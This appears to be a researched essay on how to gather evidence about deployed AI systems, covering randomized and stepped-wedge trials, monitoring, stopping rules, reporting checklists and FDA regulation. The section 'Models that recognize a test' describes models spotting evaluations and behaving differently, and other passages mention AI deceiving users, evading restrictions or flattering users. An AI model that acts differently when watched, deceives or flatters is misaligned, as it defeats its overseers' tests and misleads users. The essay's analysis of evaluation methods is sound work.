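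The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so if the main danger is to people who talk to a chatbot for hours, this trial could not have detected it.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) shows why a control group without a chatbot matters. Over a week, loneliness fell among people who talked to a chatbot every day, but it also fell in the control group. On most days, loneliness was still lower after a chatbot session than in the control group, so the chatbot may have helped, but by less than a before-and-after comparison would suggest. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also included a control group without AI, with daily checks that participants were doing their assigned activity.

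### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Other experiments test for harm that users might do to others. Governments and AI companies worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models do very well on biology benchmarks, and in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase. The paper calls it 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

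The nonprofit Active Site tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, while the other half could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

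Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

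The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often in four of five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and they generally got further before getting stuck. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is below the 3.4-fold gain on the computer tasks, although the two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

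Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, and it surprised most of them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

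After they learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems about right for a trial in which only nine people finished the core tasks.

A later reanalysis makes the result less reassuring. In one task, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials seemed to have planned correctly, yet only 12 succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' notebooks and found that at most 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models the researchers tested no longer made several of the same mistakes. Part of the protection seen in 2025 therefore came from the models' errors, and it has probably weakened since.

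### Why averages fit misuse badly

Active Site measured how much AI helped a typical paid volunteer in the Boston area. The danger from misuse depends on a few people who want to cause harm and may be more skilled, more patient or better funded than the volunteers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Suppose one user in a million is planning a serious attack, and an AI system raises that person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. A trial with 10,000 ordinary users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. The AI causes two extra successful attacks per 100 million users, which no trial could detect. But if 500 million people use the system, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 5 to 15.

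Researchers also can't let participants carry out real attacks, so they measure performance on safer tasks and judge how much the results matter. Seven of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners concerned worst-case misuse in some way. The practitioners did not expect three of the 16 to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so outsiders may never see some of the relevant evidence.

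The rule of three assumes that cases are independent. An AI system's own misconduct, such as deceiving users or getting around a restriction, breaks this assumption because copies of a model share the same training, and one unusual situation could make thousands of them misbehave at once. A trial with a million harmless conversations provides almost no evidence about a situation that never came up in any of them.

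### Models that recognize a test

Developers try to find such behavior by creating the unusual situations on purpose. This works only if the model treats the test like real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

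A model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them can pass every test and still be dangerous, though not every model that recognizes a test will behave differently. If a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real conversations but never when it recognizes a test, even a million test conversations that it recognizes would reveal no misbehavior.

A field trial largely avoids this problem because people are using the system for real work. Researchers can still reveal the test by adding special instructions or using obviously invented cases. The main weakness of a field trial is that researchers have to wait for misconduct to happen. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of 100,000 conversations will include no case. Somebody must also recognize the misconduct, which is difficult if it is a convincing lie.

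Field trials are therefore good at counting frequent misconduct in ordinary use, while tests can cover rare situations that a trial would probably miss. Developers can partly combine the two by mixing constructed cases into a system's everyday work, much as stores use mystery shoppers. The model would then be less likely to detect the test, but only if the cases were realistic.

### What monitoring adds

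Monitoring after release can cover every user, so it is much more likely than a trial to catch a rare event. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a rotavirus vaccine in the United States after a national reporting system received reports of bowel obstruction. Later research put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 infants. About 10,000 infants had received the vaccine in trials before its approval, too few to establish a risk that small.

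AI companies can search logs automatically instead of waiting for someone to complain, but when harm is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 10,000 conversations, of which nine are harmful. Reviewers could check that many and would find cases that a trial would almost certainly miss. But a monitor can't flag harm that happens after the conversation ends, such as when a patient acts on bad advice at home.

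Incident reports help fill that gap, but they are a poor way to estimate how common a harm is. People report only what they notice and connect with the AI, and the number of reports also depends on how many people use the system and how easy it is to report. A low count can therefore mean that a system is safe or that its harms are going unnoticed or unreported. A company that records incidents more thoroughly may also look more dangerous, as with crash reports for driverless cars.

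Reports also lack a control group, so they are good at detecting striking events that are hard to explain in any other way, but bad at detecting a small increase in something common. If arrest did shorten victims' lives in Milwaukee, no reporting system would have revealed it, because no doctor would have connected a heart attack with an arrest 15 years earlier. Only a comparison with the warned group could suggest a link.

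## How much field evidence should a deployment wait for?

While researchers test an AI system, most of the people it could help go without it, but deploying it untested may spread something useless or harmful. How long to wait depends on which loss is likely to be larger. Business groups tend to stress the loss from waiting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), for example, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

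### When a trial is worth the delay

Suppose a tool either helps or harms, and a trial would show which. Let *p* be the chance that it helps, *g* the benefit per month if it does, and *h* the harm per month if it doesn't. The trial delays deployment by *T* months. If the organization deploys a harmful tool without a trial, it takes *R* months to notice the harm and withdraw the tool. The trial is worth its delay if:

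*(1 − p) × R × h > p × T × g*

The left side is the expected harm that the trial prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting. Two invented cases have opposite answers. In one, a hospital group considers an AI system that decides which emergency patients can safely wait. In the other, a clinic considers one that drafts replies to questions about appointments.

| | Emergency triage | Appointment replies |
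|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tool helps | 60% | 90% |
| Monthly benefit if it helps | 5 serious complications prevented | 100 staff hours saved |
| Monthly harm if it doesn't | 5 extra serious complications | 100 staff hours lost |
| Delay for a trial | 12 months | 6 months |
| Time to notice and withdraw a harmful tool | 60 months | 2 months |
| Expected harm from deploying now | 120 complications | 20 hours |
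| Expected loss from waiting | 36 complications | 540 hours |

The triage trial is worth the wait because emergency patients suffer complications anyway, so five more each month could go unnoticed for years. If the hospitals could detect the harm within 18 months, deploying at once would be better. The clinic already times its replies and can switch the software off in a day. A trial would be worthwhile there only if the clinic would otherwise overlook a failure for four and a half years.

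Earlier evidence can also change the answer. If trials in similar hospitals had raised the chance that the triage system helps from 60% to 90%, the expected harm from deploying now would fall to 30 complications, and the expected loss from waiting would rise to 54. Waiting for a new trial would then be expected to cause more complications than it prevented.

The formula leaves out the cost of the trial and assumes that the trial gives the right answer, which a small trial often won't. *R* is probably the hardest number to estimate, because an organization may keep a tool long after it could have switched it off, for example if it has signed a contract or cut the staff who used to do the work. Arrest policies for domestic assault similarly stayed in place after replications cast doubt on them.

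### Trials that fit into a rollout

Organizations rarely give everyone a new system on the same day, because they have to install it and train people. If a lottery decides who goes first, those still waiting serve as a control group, and the rollout takes no longer than it otherwise would. The company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages could have produced stronger evidence this way. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the tool, so a six-month rollout can't show what happens after two years.

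The stepped-wedge design is a formal version of this. Every site starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen date, as in this example with four clinics.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Clinic B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Clinic C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Clinic D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

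The design's main weakness is that most of the months with AI come late. Suppose the tool does nothing, but treatment failures fall by one percentage point a month at every clinic for other reasons, from 10% in month 1 to 6% in month 5. Failures then average 7% in the clinic-months with AI and 9% in those without, so the tool seems to prevent two failures per 100 patients. Comparing clinics within the same month removes this error, but months 1 and 5 then provide no direct comparison.

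A tool whose effect grows with practice causes a subtler error. Suppose it cuts failures by one point in a clinic's first month of use and by three points in the second. Between months 2 and 3, failures fall by one point at clinic B, which has just switched, and by a further two points at clinic A, which switched a month earlier. A researcher who used A as B's control would conclude that the tool had raised failures by one point. Researchers can avoid this by comparing B only with clinics C and D, which haven't switched yet, though that uses less of the data.

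Companies often test changes to websites and apps with A/B tests, in which software randomly shows each user one of two versions and logs what they do. A test can include a million people within days because nobody has to enroll, but the logs mostly record clicks, time spent and purchases. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* notes that researchers studying health messages often measure engagement because effects on health are harder to track, and it asks researchers to explain what evidence links such measures to people's welfare. A chatbot that flatters its users might win an A/B test on return visits while giving them worse advice. A test of two chatbots also can't show whether either is better than no chatbot.

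### Stopping early

Sequential trials save time by letting researchers check the results at planned points and stop if the answer is already clear. Checking repeatedly at the usual 5% threshold makes a false success more likely, just as testing many outcomes does. With five equally spaced checks, a tool with no effect would pass at least one about 14% of the time.

A stopping rule corrects for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. One common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, is very strict early on. For five looks, the estimate at look *k* must be at least this many standard errors from zero:

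*2.04 / √(k / 5)*

The threshold for the z-statistic falls from 4.56 at the first of five looks at the data to 3.23 at the second and 2.04 at the last, which is only slightly above the 1.96 used in a trial with a single analysis. The chance of a false alarm across all five looks stays at 5%.

Trials that stop early tend to overestimate effects, for the same reason that small successful trials do. If a trial with 80% power stops for benefit at the second look, its estimate must be roughly 80% larger than the effect it was designed to detect. It will also have collected less evidence about harms. One remedy is to require strong evidence to stop for benefit but weaker evidence to stop for harm.

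Early looks at a trial's data save little time if outcomes take long to appear. When the Swedish mammography trial finished enrolling women, none had completed two years of follow-up, so an early look at the main outcome would have had little data. Early looks suit the second Penda trial in Kenya much better because its outcome is treatment failure within 14 days.

### What a trial report should contain

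CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting randomized trials in medicine, already includes any stopping rule and the reason a trial ended. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for trials of AI, known as CONSORT-AI. In a survey, 103 experts rated possible items. Then 31 people met to vote on them, and an item needed 80% support to be included.

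Under CONSORT-AI, a trial report should state which version of the system the trial used and whether it changed during the trial. It should explain what data the system received, how staff handled poor or missing data, what the system produced and how that output influenced decisions. It should also describe the skills users needed and analyze the system's errors, or explain why there was no such analysis. These details let a reader judge whether a disappointing result came from the software, from bad scans or from doctors who ignored the advice. The CONSORT-AI working group left out systems that keep learning from new data, because in 2020 it saw no tangible examples in healthcare.

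*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 later trials against the 14-item checklist. The median trial met 90% of it, but reports often omitted the version of the algorithm. A trial could meet 13 of the 14 items, or 93%, and still leave readers unable to tell which version was tested. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed or required the checklist.

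CONSORT-AI covers reporting, so a badly designed trial can satisfy it if the report describes the trial fully. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines on design and analysis as well as reporting. Under these guidelines, researchers should keep the model version fixed, plan for enough participants to compare subgroups, and state the people, task and period to which a result applies. The guidelines also call for independent checks that the code runs and that researchers registered their plans before collecting data. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

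One of its guidelines sets a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI's impact, instead of the usual 0.05. By the sample-size formula used for the Penda trial, this raises the number of participants by about 70%:

*(2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.7*

By a rough calculation from their confidence intervals, neither METR's finding that developers took 19% longer with AI nor the 26% gain from coding assistants would meet the strict threshold of *p* < 0.005. That threshold makes sense for claims that others will build on, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to deploy. The clinic with the appointment software could reasonably act on much weaker evidence, and a hospital that saw signs of extra deaths shouldn't wait for evidence that strong before switching a system off.

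### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes most medical AI through its 510(k) pathway, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer can do this without a prospective trial, and the older product may not have had one either.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices cleared by the end of 2023, 97% of them through 510(k). It found reports of randomized trials for six devices (0.9%). The true share may be higher, because only 368 devices had any details of their studies. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices approved up to August 2024. In that review, 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study, and 2% of the investigations were randomized.

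A more recent count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), linked just 34 of the devices authorized by December 2025 to registered trials, not all of them randomized. Three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The title is too strong, because the team found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and could easily have missed any that began after clearance. Some devices also don't need such a trial. Software that sharpens a scan, for instance, carries less risk than software that decides who gets treated.

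Some faults come to light after release. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices had recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Products without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The usual causes were wrong measurements and software delays or failures, which users can notice, but a manufacturer has no reason to recall a device that works as designed without helping anyone.

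Abulibdeh and colleagues propose evidence in stages: tests on existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. This would let a product reach some patients while the slower evidence is collected. But 2,000 people are too few for uncommon outcomes. If 2% of patients normally have a treatment failure, as in the second Penda trial, a trial of that size could reliably detect an improvement only if the rate fell to about 0.6%.

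The FDA is considering how to regulate medical products built on generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements but ranks a product's risk by how independently the software acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That trade suits harms that monitoring can detect quickly, but not harms such as a small rise in a common complication. The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and formal rules may be years away.

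The agency is already trying something similar. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO that lets companies release products without prior authorization while they collect data from real use. One participating company offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. The data will be much better evidence of benefit if some patients, chosen by lottery, start later.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Mukundan and colleagues describe these duties as covering risk management, testing, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a randomized trial of what happens to users. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology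 publishes voluntary guidance on showing that a system is valid before deployment.

### Too slow, unfair or too narrow?

Abulibdeh's team, which wants more trials, concedes that software changes so fast that the tested version may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. But the first Penda study and the Tutor CoPilot trial each took less than three months. Trials are slow mainly when the outcome takes a long time to appear, as cancer does, and updating the software doesn't shorten that wait.

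*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a faster alternative, in which large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely on set tasks and describe what they did. Such panels could reveal misunderstandings between people and chatbots before release. But they use stand-in tasks for high-stakes risks, so they can't show whether patients recover or students learn. A small pilot can also reveal practical problems while few people are exposed to them, but it usually has too few participants to measure benefit.

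Withholding a tool from the control group would be unethical if researchers knew the tool helped, but they run the trial to find out whether it does. Well-meant crime-prevention programs such as "Scared Straight" did harm, and the control group was better off. Where an organization can't give everyone the tool at once, a lottery is a fair way to choose who gets it first. The ethical objection gets stronger as evidence of benefit accumulates, and at some point another trial with an untreated group is hard to defend. Researchers can then compare two versions of the tool, or two ways of training people to use it.

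Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* argues that if an action might cause harm, the people proposing it should have to show that it is safe. This supports testing before deployment, but it can't by itself determine how much evidence to wait for, because going without a good tool also harms people. In the triage example, waiting leads to 36 more expected complications, and those patients matter as much as any the system might injure.

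Some critics think researchers can answer only small questions with trials. Butts and Roman (2018) argue in *Good Questions* that trials work best for simple interventions that people either get or don't, while most criminal justice policies are more complicated. They cite the sociologist Robert Sampson, who criticized criminology's turn toward experiments. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright have made a related argument, that people can infer little about other settings from a trial's result without some understanding of why the intervention worked. Butts and Roman give the example of a program for drunk drivers that accepts only volunteers with short criminal records. Random assignment makes the two groups of volunteers comparable to each other, but both may still differ from drunk drivers in general.

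Vital City replies that a trial has to be narrow to isolate a cause, and that others should treat it as one step and repeat it elsewhere. That is a good answer for a narrow question, such as which software a hospital should choose. It is less convincing for questions such as what happens to wages when most employers adopt AI. A trial that gives AI to half the workers in one company can't answer that, because wages depend on what other employers do.

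Butts and Roman want governments to treat research as a portfolio, with trials as one investment among several. They quote advisers to the US Justice Department, who said in 2016 that costly experiments are worthwhile when the consequences are profound, and cheap ones even when the consequences are modest. By the same rule, an expensive trial of emergency triage would be worthwhile, as would a quick lottery for appointment software if the clinic is introducing it gradually anyway.

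### Can ordinary records replace a trial?

Hospitals and companies already hold years of records, and analyzing them costs much less than running a trial. But if something else changed when the AI arrived, its effect could be mistaken for the AI's. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* recommends at least checking whether results were already improving beforehand.

Suppose a hospital treats 50% of sepsis patients on time in January, and the figure rises by two points a month to 60% in June. The hospital installs an AI alert in July, and the average for the next six months is 64%.

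| Comparison | Expected without the alert, July to December | Apparent effect of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the previous six months | 55% | +9 points |
| Earlier trend continues | 67% | −3 points |
| Same gain as similar hospitals without the alert, which improved by 11 points | 66% | −2 points |

The simple before-and-after comparison makes the alert look like a clear success, while the other two suggest slight harm. Each depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from the records. The trend might have leveled off in July, since the easiest improvements often come first. The third method, difference-in-differences, depends on all the hospitals improving equally without the alert, which they wouldn't have done if this hospital also hired more nurses.

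Records are good enough when the effect is much larger than any of these errors could be. If on-time treatment had jumped from 60% to 95% in the week the alert went live, with no other change, few people would ask for a trial. Most effects found in trials of AI are much smaller. Records are also sometimes the only option, as when a new law or a model update reaches everyone on the same day. Even then, an organization can improve its evidence by collecting outcomes for several months beforehand and publishing its planned comparison before it sees the results.
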